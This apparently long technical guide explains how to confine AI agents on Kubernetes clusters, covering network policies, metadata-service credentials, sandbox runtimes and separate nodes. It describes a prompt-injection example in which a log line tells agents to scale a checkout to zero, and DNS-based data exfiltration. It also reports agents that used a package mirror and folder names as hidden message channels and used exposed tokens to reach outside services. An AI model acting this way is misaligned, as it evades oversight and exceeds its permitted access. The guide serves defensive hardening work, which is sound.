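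A successful connection proves that the route is open. A refusal often means that the connection attempt reached a machine where nothing was listening on that port, so it shouldn't count as proof of a block. A timeout is stronger evidence of a block, because firewalls and network policies often discard forbidden traffic without replying, but it isn't conclusive because the service may be down. To test indirect reach, the team can ask each service that fetches files to fetch a harmless one from an address the team controls, then check whether the request arrives.

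Connection tests miss ports that are closed when the test runs. Bufalino and colleagues checked each application twice because some ports change every time an application starts, but they acknowledge they could still have missed ports that open only in response to traffic. They also discarded about 8% of the misconfigurations they first identified, because their tool had wrongly reported random ports for UDP, a protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection.

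### The ticket agent's list

In the example company, both the configuration and the tests show that the ticket agent can connect to all 200 services. Of these, 30 answer without a login, including name lookup, which the agent needs.

| | No login | Login required | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent needs it | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent doesn't need it | 29 | 167 | 196 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The 29 services in the second row that require no login deserve attention first, because the agent can already use them. They include the log store and the package mirror. The other 167 are less urgent, but the agent can use each one if it finds a credential that works there.

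The company's firewall blocks connections from the agent's pod to the internet, so the agent's direct reach includes no internet addresses. But the agent can connect to the mirror, which downloads packages from the internet for any caller. A path of two arrows therefore leads from the agent to the internet, and the agent's indirect reach includes at least the public package registries. If the firewall lets the mirror connect anywhere, the second, pessimistic calculation adds the rest of the internet.

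The ticket agent never installs software, so the company can block its connection to the mirror, but that may not be enough. Suppose another of the 29 services starts software builds for any caller, and a build can download whatever packages the caller names through the mirror. The agent then still has a longer path to the internet, through the build service and the mirror. The company will notice this path only if it recomputes what the agent can reach after each change.

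Even if the agent could connect only to the four services it needs, it would still have limited, indirect access to the internet. The gateway sends the agent's prompts to an outside model provider, and the name lookup service normally forwards queries for outside names to outside servers. The company can restrict both services, but it can't remove these paths entirely if the agent depends on them.

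### How common missing and faulty policies are

Bufalino and colleagues recently examined 287 open-source applications from six publishers, packaged as Helm charts, which are packages of configuration that teams install on their clusters. Of these charts, 241 (84%) either had no network policy or left it switched off. The result varied greatly by publisher. Bitnami writes charts for other organisations to install, and 156 of its 158 had no active policy. Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency write charts for their own software, and an active policy was missing from 2 of Wikimedia's 27 charts and none of the agency's 19.

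Some publishers replied that users should write their own policies because each cluster is different. This argument has some merit, but a team that installs such a chart without adding a policy gets an open network.

The researchers also enabled the policies in all 101 charts that had them. In 18 of these charts, other pods could still connect to misconfigured ports. Some of those ports changed at every start, and some policies covered pods that used the node's network, where policies have no effect. The paper concludes that enabling policies did not fix the misconfigurations "in most cases", which seems too strong for 18 charts out of 101.

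A live cluster may have network policies that its charts lack, because a company can add them after installation. According to a 2023 figure from Wiz, reported by The Stack, only 9% of clusters across more than 200,000 cloud accounts had namespaces with network policies. That figure is now old, and Wiz sells cloud security. The public summary of Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025) describes progress on other weaknesses, including a 50% drop in publicly exposed pods with severe vulnerabilities, but doesn't give a newer figure for network policies.

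Recent surveys are broader. In Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026), 78% of 600 IT professionals surveyed in August and September 2025 reported a misconfiguration in the past year, but this includes every kind of misconfigured infrastructure or service. Cloud Native Now's *Survey Surfaces Myriad Kubernetes Networking Challenges* covers a poll of 232 IT professionals by Isovalent, which develops a widely used network plugin. In that poll, 52% named securing communication between clusters as a top security challenge, and 39% named keeping the tenants of a shared cluster apart. These answers reflect administrators' concerns and don't measure how many clusters are open, so a team that takes over an unfamiliar cluster should assume that its network is open until tests from the agent's pod show otherwise.

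## Restricting traffic to what the task needs

The ticket agent needs four services but can connect to all 200. The company can block its access to the other 196 with a network policy, if it writes the policy correctly and the cluster's network plugin enforces it.

### How Kubernetes evaluates a network policy

A network policy selects pods by their labels and covers their outbound connections (egress), their inbound connections (ingress) or both. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod that no policy selects allows all inbound and outbound connections. If any policy that selects a pod covers egress, the pod can open only the outbound connections those policies allow. Ingress works the same way, except that a pod always accepts connections from its own node. Replies to an allowed connection need no separate rule.

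If several policies select the same pod, Kubernetes combines their lists of allowed traffic, so their order doesn't matter and no policy can block what another allows. Both the sender's outbound rules and the receiver's inbound rules must allow a connection between two pods.

In the notation of the previous section, let *P*(*a*) be the set of policies that select pod *a* for outbound traffic, and let *L*(*p*) be the destinations that policy *p* lists. Let *E*(*a*) be the set of destinations to which the outbound rules let *a* send. If *P*(*a*) is empty, *E*(*a*) contains every destination; otherwise it is the union of *L*(*p*) over every *p* in *P*(*a*). The inbound policies determine *I*(*b*), the set of pods from which *b* accepts connections, in the same way. Pod *b* is within the direct reach *D*(*a*) only if *b* is in *E*(*a*) and *a* is in *I*(*b*).

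Adding a policy with an empty list to an open pod therefore reduces *E*(*a*) from every destination to none, but adding it to a pod that already has a list of allowed destinations changes nothing.

Either team can block a connection, because both ends must allow it. If the log store's owners accept connections only from a dashboard, the ticket agent can't connect to it, even when the agent's outbound traffic is unrestricted. This requirement can also cause puzzling failures. If the ticket system's owners refuse inbound connections by default, the support team's new outbound rule won't work until those owners add the agent to their list of allowed sources.

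The `policyTypes` field sets which directions of traffic a policy covers. If the field is missing, Kubernetes applies the policy to inbound traffic, and to outbound traffic only if the policy contains outbound rules. A policy with neither the field nor any rules therefore blocks only inbound connections, even if its author meant to block everything.

### A policy for the ticket agent

The support team can write one policy that refuses all traffic and another that allows the four services. The namespaces, labels and port numbers below are invented, except the usual ones for name lookup.

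```yaml
# 1. Refuse all connections for every pod in the "support" namespace.
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: refuse-all
  namespace: support
spec:
  podSelector: {}          # empty: selects every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes:             # no rules follow, so this allows nothing
  - Ingress
  - Egress
---
# 2. Let the ticket agent open connections to its four services.
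apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: ticket-agent-outbound
  namespace: support
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: ticket-agent}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:                    # name lookup
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:         # no dash here: both conditions must hold
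        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:                    # gateway to the language model
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: model-gateway}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  - to:                    # ticket system
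    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: tickets}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: ticket-api}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
  - to:                    # search index of past tickets
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: search}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: past-tickets}
    ports:
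    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9200}
```

The first policy affects every pod in the namespace, so the team has to write rules for its other programs before applying it. The second has to allow DNS lookups, because blocking all outbound traffic would block them too. Neither policy allows traffic to the API server, so the agent can no longer reach it.

Adding a dash before `podSelector` in the second policy's name-lookup rule would create two separate conditions. The agent could then connect on port 53 to any pod in `kube-system`, and to any pod in its own namespace with the `kube-dns` label. The command `kubectl describe` shows how Kubernetes has interpreted a policy.

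The team should apply the policies before it starts the agent. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a pod created before the plugin has processed a new policy may start unprotected. Plugins also differ in whether they cut open connections, so the team should restart the agent if it is already running.

### What the remaining four services can reach

The number of services the agent can reach directly falls from 200 to 4, a 98% reduction. The 196 it can no longer reach directly include all 29 unneeded services that require no login.

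But the 98% figure counts only direct connections. Suppose the ticket system displays pictures by fetching them from whatever web address a ticket contains. Anyone who can write a ticket can then choose where the system sends requests, and its own outbound traffic may still be open. In the pessimistic calculation from the previous section, which allows for flaws in such services, the agent can still reach all 200 services through the ticket system. The company also has to restrict the outbound connections of the four services, starting with the services that fetch addresses supplied by callers.

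The gateway also needs an outbound rule that lets it connect only to the model provider. Podala Narasimha notes that anything in the agent's prompts still goes to the provider, so the company has to limit what sensitive data enters them. A network policy also does not stop the agent from misusing an allowed service, for example by closing other customers' tickets.

### Rules based on addresses or hostnames

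The policies above identify destinations by label, which works only inside the cluster. For outside destinations, standard Kubernetes policies offer rules based on ranges of network addresses. These rules run in the existing plugin at no extra cost, but somebody has to update them whenever an outside service changes its addresses. For this reason, Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, part of the documentation for a widely used plugin, recommends them only as a last resort. They suit destinations with fixed addresses, such as a model provider reached through a private link.

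Hostname rules let the team write a name instead. Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* describes a pod that may connect to `api.github.com` and no other outside service. When the pod looks up that name, a proxy inspects the request, and Cilium records the addresses in the reply and lets the pod connect to them. In the demonstration, a connection to `api.github.com` succeeds, and one to `support.github.com` times out after five seconds.

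The plugin still enforces these rules by address, so it can't distinguish between sites that share one. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* warns that allowing `compute.googleapis.com` also allows traffic to the other Google Cloud APIs, because they share a range of addresses. Many unrelated websites also share addresses because they use the same content delivery network.

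The large cloud providers have their own versions of hostname rules. Podala Narasimha writes that the standard plugin for Amazon's managed Kubernetes, EKS, lacks them. That is still true of ordinary nodes, but AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced hostname rules for nodes that EKS launches in its Auto Mode. AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode* explains that an administrator must first turn on the controller that handles policies. Microsoft offers hostname rules for its Kubernetes service, AKS, as a paid add-on and warns that pods using it may slow down above 1,000 requests per second.

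| Version | Where it works | Control over name lookups | Another limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cilium | Clusters with the Cilium plugin | Can restrict lookups to listed names | Depends on a lookup proxy |
| Google (GKE) | Clusters with Google's Dataplane V2 | None: pods can look up any name | 50 addresses per policy |
| Microsoft (AKS) | Clusters with Microsoft's Cilium-based networking | Doesn't accept a wildcard for all names | No rules for Kubernetes service names |
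| Amazon (EKS) | Auto Mode nodes only | Filters lookups against the allowed names | No effect on other nodes in a mixed cluster |

The limit on EKS matters if a cluster has both Auto Mode and ordinary nodes. An agent could start on either, and its hostname rules have no effect on ordinary nodes. The team can prevent this by restricting the agent's pod to Auto Mode nodes.

The ticket agent needs no hostname rules, because all four of its services are inside the cluster. They belong on the gateway.

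### An outbound proxy that inspects requests

An outbound proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs and can examine each request before sending it. It can allow an agent to read from a code-hosting site but not upload to it, which hostname rules can't do. It can also distinguish between sites that share an IP address.

Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* describes routing outbound traffic through proxies on dedicated nodes. The number of proxies rises and falls with traffic, and administrators combine them with network policies and rules on the content of requests. This is the most expensive choice to run because the company pays for the extra machines and someone has to maintain the rules. The proxy also has to decrypt encrypted requests to inspect them, so the agent must trust a certificate that the company controls.

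The proxy works only if the agent has no other way out. A standard network policy can't redirect traffic through the proxy, but it can block every other route. The agent then has no outside access until someone configures it to use the proxy. The proxy is also another service that makes requests for its callers, so if it can connect anywhere, a flaw in it could have the same effect as the flaws in OpenAI's package mirror. Data can still leave through any approved site that accepts uploads.

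### Cluster-wide rules for administrators

Each standard network policy applies to only one namespace, so the example company would need a refuse-all policy in each of its 25 namespaces. Any team able to edit policies in its own namespace could undo the one there. The newer ClusterNetworkPolicy object lets administrators set rules for many namespaces at once.

These policies come in two tiers. The plugin checks the Admin tier first, then ordinary network policies, then the Baseline tier. An Admin rule can deny a connection, accept it, or pass the decision to the ordinary policies. Teams can use their own policies to override a Baseline rule, which is only a default, but not an Admin denial. The company could use an Admin rule to block every agent from connecting to the log store, and a Baseline rule to refuse traffic between namespaces unless a team allows it.

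According to Kubernetes, a ClusterNetworkPolicy, unlike an ordinary network policy, doesn't block connections to its selected pods just because its rules don't mention them. A policy with only accept rules therefore blocks nothing. If an Admin rule accepts a connection, later rules aren't checked, so a broad accept rule for a monitoring tool could override the ticket agent's refuse-all policy.

As of late 2026, the standard's main drawback is that it isn't finished. Kubernetes (2025) explained why this type of object would replace two earlier ones. *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* (Seetharaman, 2026) presented the current alpha version in June, and the developers were aiming for a beta around KubeCon North America later in the year. *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google began offering the standard as a preview in August,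 for Kubernetes 1.36 and later. Amazon has offered a version since December 2025, but under its own interface name, so policies need editing to move between the two. Isovalent lists support for the standard in version 1.20 of Cilium, which already had its own cluster-wide policies.

AWS's guide also says EKS denies traffic that no policy matches. This conflicts with AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies*, which says Kubernetes restricts no traffic by default. Administrators should test their own cluster before relying on either statement.

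### How these restrictions fail

The team soon notices mistakes that stop the agent from working, but when a mistake leaves the agent with too much access, nothing appears to be wrong.

Unrestricted name lookup belongs to the second group. The example policy lets the agent look up any name, including outside ones, as do Cilium's sample policy and the one in Podala Narasimha's paper. A manipulated agent could put data into the names it looks up under an outside domain, and whoever runs that domain's server would receive the data without the agent opening a connection to the internet. In the lookup logs, this would appear as many long, random-looking names under one unfamiliar domain. A standard network policy can't filter names, but Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* shows how to allow only listed names. The ticket agent needs to look up only three, one for each of its other services.

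Network policies also usually fail on pods that use the node's own network, because most plugins can't tell the pods' traffic from the node's. An agent pod is on the node's network if it has the same IP address as its node. Podala Narasimha recommends enforcing Kubernetes' strictest built-in pod security standard, which makes the API server reject such pods.

A refuse-all policy in the namespace makes a misspelt label easy to notice. If someone deploys the agent with the label `ticket-agnet`, the agent loses all its connections and the team finds the mistake within minutes. Without the refuse-all policy, the agent works perfectly and can connect to everything, because no policy selects it. Labels can also be on the wrong object. InfoQ's diagnostic agent runs each investigation as a Kubernetes Job, which starts a pod for one piece of work. The shortened sample configuration puts a label for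 the agent's level of trust on the Job but not on the pod it creates. A network policy that selected pods by this label would match nothing until someone added the label to the pod.

During an outage, an engineer may add a temporary policy that allows all outbound traffic and forget to remove it. Since policies only add permissions, the ticket agent's allowlist stays in place but no longer restricts anything. No error appears, so the team has to check every policy that selects the pod, not only the one it wrote. InfoQ's practitioners describe the same problem with roles, and use a tool that compares the cluster with an approved configuration and reverts differences. For network policies, the comparison has to include new objects, because the engineer added a policy instead of changing an existing one. An Admin denial would have kept the most sensitive services blocked despite the temporary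 policy.

Other plugins enforce policies but ignore them for certain pods. AWS's standard plugin applies policies only on Linux nodes that run as ordinary cloud machines, not on Windows nodes or Fargate, AWS's service for running containers without managing machines. The plugin also skips pods that are started directly rather than managed by an object such as a Deployment, so a team that tries out its agent this way may be testing it without any restrictions. Upgrades can also leave policies unenforced. Tigera's *What’s New in Calico v3.32* warns that this version of the Calico plugin no longer enforces the two types of object that ClusterNetworkPolicy replaced. In each case, connections that the policy should block succeed, so the team needs to repeat its connection tests after an upgrade or a change of node type.

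### A design in which the agent has no route to the control interface

The ticket agent never needs the API server, but some agents are built to manage the cluster. For these, Podala Narasimha's October 2026 reference design puts the gateway and tool servers between the agent and the API server. Each tool server holds its own credentials and has narrow permissions.

The gateway checks the details of a request as well as the tool it names. This matters because permission to change how many copies of a program run normally includes permission to set the number to zero, which shuts the program down. The API server then applies a second set of rules, which would still stop an agent that got around the gateway with a stolen token.

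In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses a log line to tell any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout by scaling it to zero copies. A read-only agent summarises the logs for a second agent, which plans the changes. If the second agent follows the instruction, the gateway rejects the request for zero copies. If the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects it.

The design has drawbacks. Blocking outbound traffic breaks tools that fetch documentation, human approval slows repairs, and a summary can omit details that the second agent needs. The gateway and tool servers also become attractive targets because they now hold the credentials. The gateway can't block a change that is permitted but unwise, so a manipulated agent could still restart the wrong program.

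The paper reports no measured results, so it doesn't show how many attacks the design stops, how much delay it adds or how often people have to approve requests. Podala Narasimha proposes experiments, including one that would switch off each layer in turn to check that the next one stops the attack on its own. Until someone runs them, the case for the design rests on reasoning alone. The argument about network routes seems the strongest, since an agent with no route to the API server can't send it a request, however well an attacker manipulates the model. The claim that several layers will rarely fail together is harder to accept without tests, because the same team may write the rules for all of them and make the same mistake in each.

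### When the agent's needs vary

InfoQ objects that nobody can write a network policy for whatever an agent may decide it needs. The objection has some merit when investigations differ, because a policy that covers every possible investigation gives most of them far too much access, and a narrow one makes some of them fail.

The usual reply is to set access for each type of task instead of for the agent as a whole. Running each investigation as a separate Job makes this practical, because each Job gets its own pod and a policy can select that pod by a task-type label. An investigation that needs only logs would get a route only to the log service. If it needed more access, it could stop and hand over its evidence, and a new Job could continue with wider access. InfoQ reports that a Job takes two to five seconds to start and an investigation takes ninety seconds to fifteen minutes, so the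 delay would be small.

Something outside the model has to choose the task type. If the agent chose it, text in a log could lead it to pick the type with the widest access. The type could instead be based on the alert that started the investigation, and a person would have to approve any change to one with wider access.

InfoQ's system widens access in stages as the team's trust in the agent grows. To leave the first stage, the agent must handle at least 100 incidents with more than 95% diagnostic accuracy and attempt no unsafe actions. If it later acts outside its permitted scope, it goes back a stage. With four stages and three environments, the team already has twelve sets of permissions to maintain. Adding task types would multiply that number, so a team would want only a few broad types.

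The objection is strongest for an agent that researches questions on the open web, since nobody can list in advance every site it will need. For such an agent, it makes more sense to restrict access to internal services. Podala Narasimha cites a rule of thumb from Willison and Meta that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change things. A web research agent needs the first and some of the third, so the company should give it no routes to internal services that hold sensitive data or can take powerful actions. A second agent without internet access can then use its findings, although they are still untrusted text.

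## Separating the machines and helper services that agents share

A network policy restricts the ticket agent's pod, but other teams' pods may run on the same node and use the same helper services, such as a package mirror or cache. An agent that takes control of the node or a helper service can access other workloads even if its own pod has no network route to them.

### What pods on one node share

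Ordinary containers on a node share the operating-system kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and network connections for the whole machine. The kernel also keeps the containers apart, so a single flaw in it can be enough for a program to escape its container, as Podala Narasimha points out. Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts the Kata Containers project, describes how an attacker may then gain access to the host's kernel, list the workloads it can find and move through the cluster.

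An attacker with full control of a node can read the memory and files of every pod there, including passwords and service-account tokens, and also gets the kubelet's identity. Kubernetes normally lets a kubelet read only the Secrets that pods on its own node use, and request tokens only for those pods' accounts. Losing one node therefore doesn't directly expose every Secret in the cluster, but one of the pods' accounts may have much wider permissions.

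The node usually has a cloud identity as well. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* explains that an EKS node can attach network interfaces and look up information about its cluster. The node needs these rights to start up and give pods their addresses, but the pods rarely need them.

A network policy gives little protection once an attacker controls the agent's node. The network plugin usually enforces the ticket agent's outbound rules on that node, so the attacker can remove them. Other nodes still enforce the inbound rules of their own pods, but the attacker can send traffic as any pod on the captured node. The attacker's direct reach therefore grows from *D*(*a*) to at least the union of *D*(*b*) over every pod *b* on the node. If one of those pods is allowed to query the log store, the attacker can query it too.

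### Keeping pods away from the node's cloud credentials

An agent can get its node's cloud credentials without escaping its container if its pod can request them from the metadata service. Amazon's original metadata service answers any simple request. The newer version, IMDSv2, requires the caller to obtain a session token with a PUT request and include it in each later request. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, the token can last from one second to six hours.

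Sessions mainly protect against indirect access, where a caller gets another service to fetch an address for it. Many such services can send only simple requests, so the caller can't use them to send the PUT request that starts a session. But a program running its own commands in a pod can send that request itself, and the hop limit helps in that case.

Each machine that forwards a network packet lowers the packet's counter by one, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The metadata service sends the session token in a packet whose counter starts at a low value called the hop limit. With a limit of 1, the packet can reach a program on the node's own network, but the node discards it before it reaches a container with a separate network, which is one hop further away. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) treated this as a compatibility problem,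 because some containerised programs had a legitimate use for the service. A limit of 2 lets the token reach those programs, but also every other pod on the node.

The hosting company Convox documents a hop limit setting, *imds_http_hop_limit*, that applies only to session tokens, so it has no effect if the machine still accepts requests without a session. An administrator therefore has to require sessions as well as set the limit to 1. Even together, these settings don't stop a pod that uses the node's own network, because its traffic has no extra hop to cross.

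A blocking rule in the network policy adds protection that doesn't depend on these settings. The ticket agent's policy already blocks the metadata service because its address isn't among the allowed destinations. An agent that researches the open web needs a broader rule, which should exclude the metadata address along with the usual private ranges:

```yaml
egress:
- to:
  - ipBlock:
      cidr: 0.0.0.0/0        # any IPv4 address, except:
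      except:
      - 10.0.0.0/8           # private networks
      - 172.16.0.0/12
      - 192.168.0.0/16
      - 169.254.0.0/16       # includes the metadata service
```

Amazon also offers the service at an IPv6 address, `fd00:ec2::254`. The rule above allows no IPv6 traffic, but a rule that only denies the IPv4 address would leave the IPv6 address open on machines that use IPv6.

The company should also give the node's cloud role few rights, in case these defences fail. Teams often add a permission to the role, such as access to a storage bucket, because one pod needs it. Every pod that can get the node's credentials then has that permission too. Giving the one pod its own cloud identity avoids this, and the section on short-lived credentials explains how to set one up.

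### Defaults at the cloud providers

Amazon's defaults depend on how the nodes are created. The Amazon Linux 2023 machine image requires sessions but sets the hop limit to 2, so ordinary pods can get the node's credentials. Veritas' *IMDSv2 Configuration Impact on Amazon Linux 2023 in EKS Managed Node Groups* reports that EKS lowers the limit to 1 when it manages the nodes and the customer supplies no launch template (a saved machine configuration). The engineer wcarlsen (2026) found in March that some EKS setups still left the limit at 2, and called the fix relatively simple with few side effects.

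The advice also conflicts. Kubernetes' *Instance Metadata Service*, a guide for a tool that creates clusters on Amazon's cloud, recommends a limit of 2 for containers, while AWS's security advice for EKS is to block pods from reaching the service. A limit of 2 suits pods that need information about their machine, but agents rarely do, so 1 is better for nodes that run agents. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* says that changing an account's default doesn't affect existing machines, so an administrator also has to change or replace the nodes already running.

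The security company ARMO describes a metadata server on each node of GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes, that exchanges a pod's service-account token for a short-lived Google token. The pod then acts under its own identity instead of the node's. As of 2025, Google always used this exchange on its Autopilot clusters, but administrators of its Standard clusters had to enable it. A rule that blocks the metadata address entirely could break the exchange for pods that need it. On Microsoft's AKS, pods could reach the metadata service by default in 2025, and Microsoft offered a way to block that access as a preview feature. These defaults change, so testing the connection from the agent's pod is more reliable than consulting a list of defaults.

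### Giving a pod its own kernel

A runtime is the software that starts containers on a node. In Kubernetes, the company can set the runtime for each pod through the `runtimeClassName` field in the pod's description, so it can run agents under a stricter runtime than its other programs.

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most of the container's system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel, so less of the host's kernel is open to attack. Kata Containers instead runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker then has to break out of the virtual machine as well as the container.

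In November 2026 Amazon introduced a similar option, Nitro Sandboxes. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that each sandbox takes processors and memory from a parent machine but runs beside it, not inside it. Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides hardware among virtual machines, enforces the boundary directly. A confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators and can withhold secrets from the sandbox until it proves what software it is running.

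| Runtime | What the pod still shares with the host | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | The baseline |
| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel | Slower for programs that make many system calls |
| Kata Containers | The hypervisor and hardware | A separate kernel to start and run for each pod |
| Nitro Sandboxes | The hypervisor and hardware | No direct use of graphics processors, and limits on density |

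InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the limits in Amazon's documentation. A machine can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and sandboxes can use only half the compute on machines whose processor cores run two threads each. Amazon doesn't charge extra for the feature, but a company whose programs use the full compute of those machines might need about twice as many.

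Good comparative measurements are scarce. Amazon claims near-native speed for its sandboxes. Anthropic's documentation compares several isolation technologies but rates their overhead in words such as "very low". A company would do better to time its own agent under each runtime, because the slowdown depends heavily on the work. Suppose the ticket agent takes ten seconds per ticket, nine and a half of them waiting for the model. A runtime that doubled the remaining half-second would add only 5% to the total. An agent that compiles software makes system calls constantly and could slow down far more.

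None of these runtimes removes a network route or a credential. A pod in its own virtual machine can still query the log store if the network allows it, and may still get the node's credentials from the metadata service. ARMO also notes that agents can do harm through valid operations inside a sandbox. At Hugging Face, a separate kernel for each worker might have kept agents from taking over a node through a kernel flaw, but it wouldn't have hidden the credentials in the worker's environment.

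### The Agent Sandbox project

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running agents and the code they generate. Kubernetes (2026) explains that its usual objects suit agents poorly, because a long-lived agent is mostly idle but has to keep its files and network name. A team could combine three kinds of object for each agent, but this is hard to manage at scale. The project replaces them with a single object called a Sandbox, which manages one pod with a stable name and storage, and can pause and resume it.

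Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* says that the project leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor or Kata Containers, which means a sandbox object provides less isolation by itself than its name suggests. The basic example in the project's instructions doesn't choose a runtime, so on most clusters it would start an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel.

Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* supplies a sample rule that makes the API server reject any Sandbox that doesn't use gVisor and nodes set aside for it, or that uses service-account tokens, host folders or the node's network. On Amazon's cloud, a hop limit of 2 lets pods with their own network reach the metadata service, so the policy's documentation is too optimistic in saying that the ban on the node's network effectively blocks that service.

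Network isolation depends on how the team creates the Sandbox. Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.2.1!* introduced a default network policy for Sandboxes made from a template. It blocks cluster addresses, the company's cloud network and the metadata service, unless the template sets its own policy or turns the feature off. The ticket agent would need its own rules to reach its four services, which are all inside the cluster. The announcement doesn't list the public internet among the blocked destinations, so the default may not stop data from leaving.

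Google made its version of Agent Sandbox generally available on GKE in May 2026. By late November, the project's instructions used version 1.0.2, although the interface was still labeled beta (`v1beta1`). Podala Narasimha's October sample uses the older `v1alpha1`, so teams that copy it must update it. Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.5.0rc1!* warned early testers that they couldn't yet convert existing objects and needed a clean installation, so teams upgrading from an old version should check the migration instructions first.

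Creating a new sandbox for each session keeps one user's data away from the next, but starting one takes time, so a warm pool keeps some ready. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) gives Google's own figures of 300 sandboxes allocated per second in a cluster, with 90% of allocations complete within 200 milliseconds. These figures measure allocation from the pool, so they don't show how much gVisor slows the agent afterwards.

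### Separate nodes or a separate cluster

A stricter runtime makes a node harder to take over, and separating nodes limits what an attacker gains by doing so. An administrator can reserve a group of nodes for agents with a taint, a mark that keeps away any pod without a matching exception, called a toleration. The agents' pods also need a node selector, because the toleration lets them run on the reserved nodes but doesn't keep them off the others.

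Suppose the ticket agent's node in the example company runs 20 pods from 20 different workloads, each with three Secrets of its own. An attacker who takes over the node gets all 60 Secrets, including those of the 19 other workloads. The table compares this with nodes that run only agents.

| Pods on the node | Other workloads exposed | Their Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pods from 20 workloads | 19 | 57 |
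| 5 pods for each of 4 different agents | 3 | 9 |
| 20 copies of the ticket agent | 0 | 0 |

Moving the agents to their own nodes reduces the number of other workloads exposed from 19 to 3, a drop of 84%. The true counts are somewhat higher because most clusters run a few system programs, such as log collectors, on every node. With three of these, the counts become 22, 6 and 3. System programs sometimes have permissions across the whole cluster, so the company should check their service accounts before relying on the separation. It should also count the workloads exposed over time, since Kubernetes moves pods between nodes. If an attacker held the mixed node for a week while two pods from new workloads arrived each day, 14 more workloads would be exposed.

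A separate node group suits most agents that run code or read text from strangers. The company pays for some idle capacity, because other teams can't use the group's spare room. The agents also still share the API server, name lookup and administrators with everyone else. A separate cluster is the better choice if agents run attack code on purpose, their tools need cluster-wide permissions, or the existing cluster holds data that the company can't risk losing. It needs a second control plane, with its own upgrades and monitoring, and it helps only if no credential opens both clusters. At Hugging Face, one connector's credential gave agents access beyond the cluster where they found it.

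Kubernetes 1.37, released in August 2026, has a beta feature that lets the kubelet and other node programs run without full rights on the host, according to IT-Administrator's *Kubernetes 1.37 bringt Rootless-Betrieb voran*. An attacker who escapes through one of these programs then doesn't automatically control the machine. An administrator has to prepare each node, some network and storage plugins may not work with the feature, and it doesn't protect against kernel flaws.

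### Rules for helper services

Separate nodes don't help if every agent uses the same package mirror with the same password, as many did at OpenAI before July. Each workload should have its own credential, so that the company can tell from the logs which workload did what and can revoke one credential without stopping the others. This is less convenient for developers because a script copied from another project won't work until it has its own credential, and someone has to build a system that issues credentials automatically.

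An agent may not need to hold a credential. METR's *sandbox network isolation* describes an evaluation platform where a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all calls to the model. The sandbox has neither a provider's key nor the address of the model gateway, and can't open outbound connections by default. However, the trusted program needs careful protection because its outbound traffic is unrestricted.

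Agents should have read-only access to helper services by default. Installing a package requires only read access, so a separate build job can hold the publishing credential. A researcher who wants to share a patched library then has to submit it to that job instead of uploading it from a running container. If someone has to review the submission, a one-minute step may become an hour's wait.

No agent should be able to write to storage that another agent reads. Docker's *Security model* describes this risk in Docker's own sandboxes, which can share a store of instructions and scripts for agents. If one sandbox can change the store, an agent in another may later follow the changed instructions, so Docker treats both sandboxes as part of the same trust boundary. The restriction has to cover names and labels as well as file contents, because OpenAI's agents wrote messages in folder names. Even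 a read-only mirror may let agents pass small amounts of information if callers can see which packages it has cached, since one agent can request a package and another can see that it has been cached.

Separate storage means keeping several copies of the same files and waiting longer for first downloads. Separation is harder on researchers who study cooperating agents, because sharing files is the easiest way for those agents to work together. These researchers need a message service with access limited to one experiment and logs that someone reads. Logs are not enough without a clear response. For example, OpenAI linked an alert on June 27 to agents using the mirror as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the evaluation.

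A helper service should fetch only from a list of destinations the company has approved, and a network rule on the service's own pods should enforce that list. For a package mirror, the list might contain three or four public registries. Researchers then have to wait for approval when they need a package from anywhere else.

Services that read the web also need limits on the kinds of requests they allow. OpenAI's research environment included a web cache that gave some workloads controlled internet access. On May 26, agents that had reached the internet through this cache used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. A cache that could only retrieve pages would have made this harder, but it would also break legitimate tools that send search terms in the same kind of request used for uploads.

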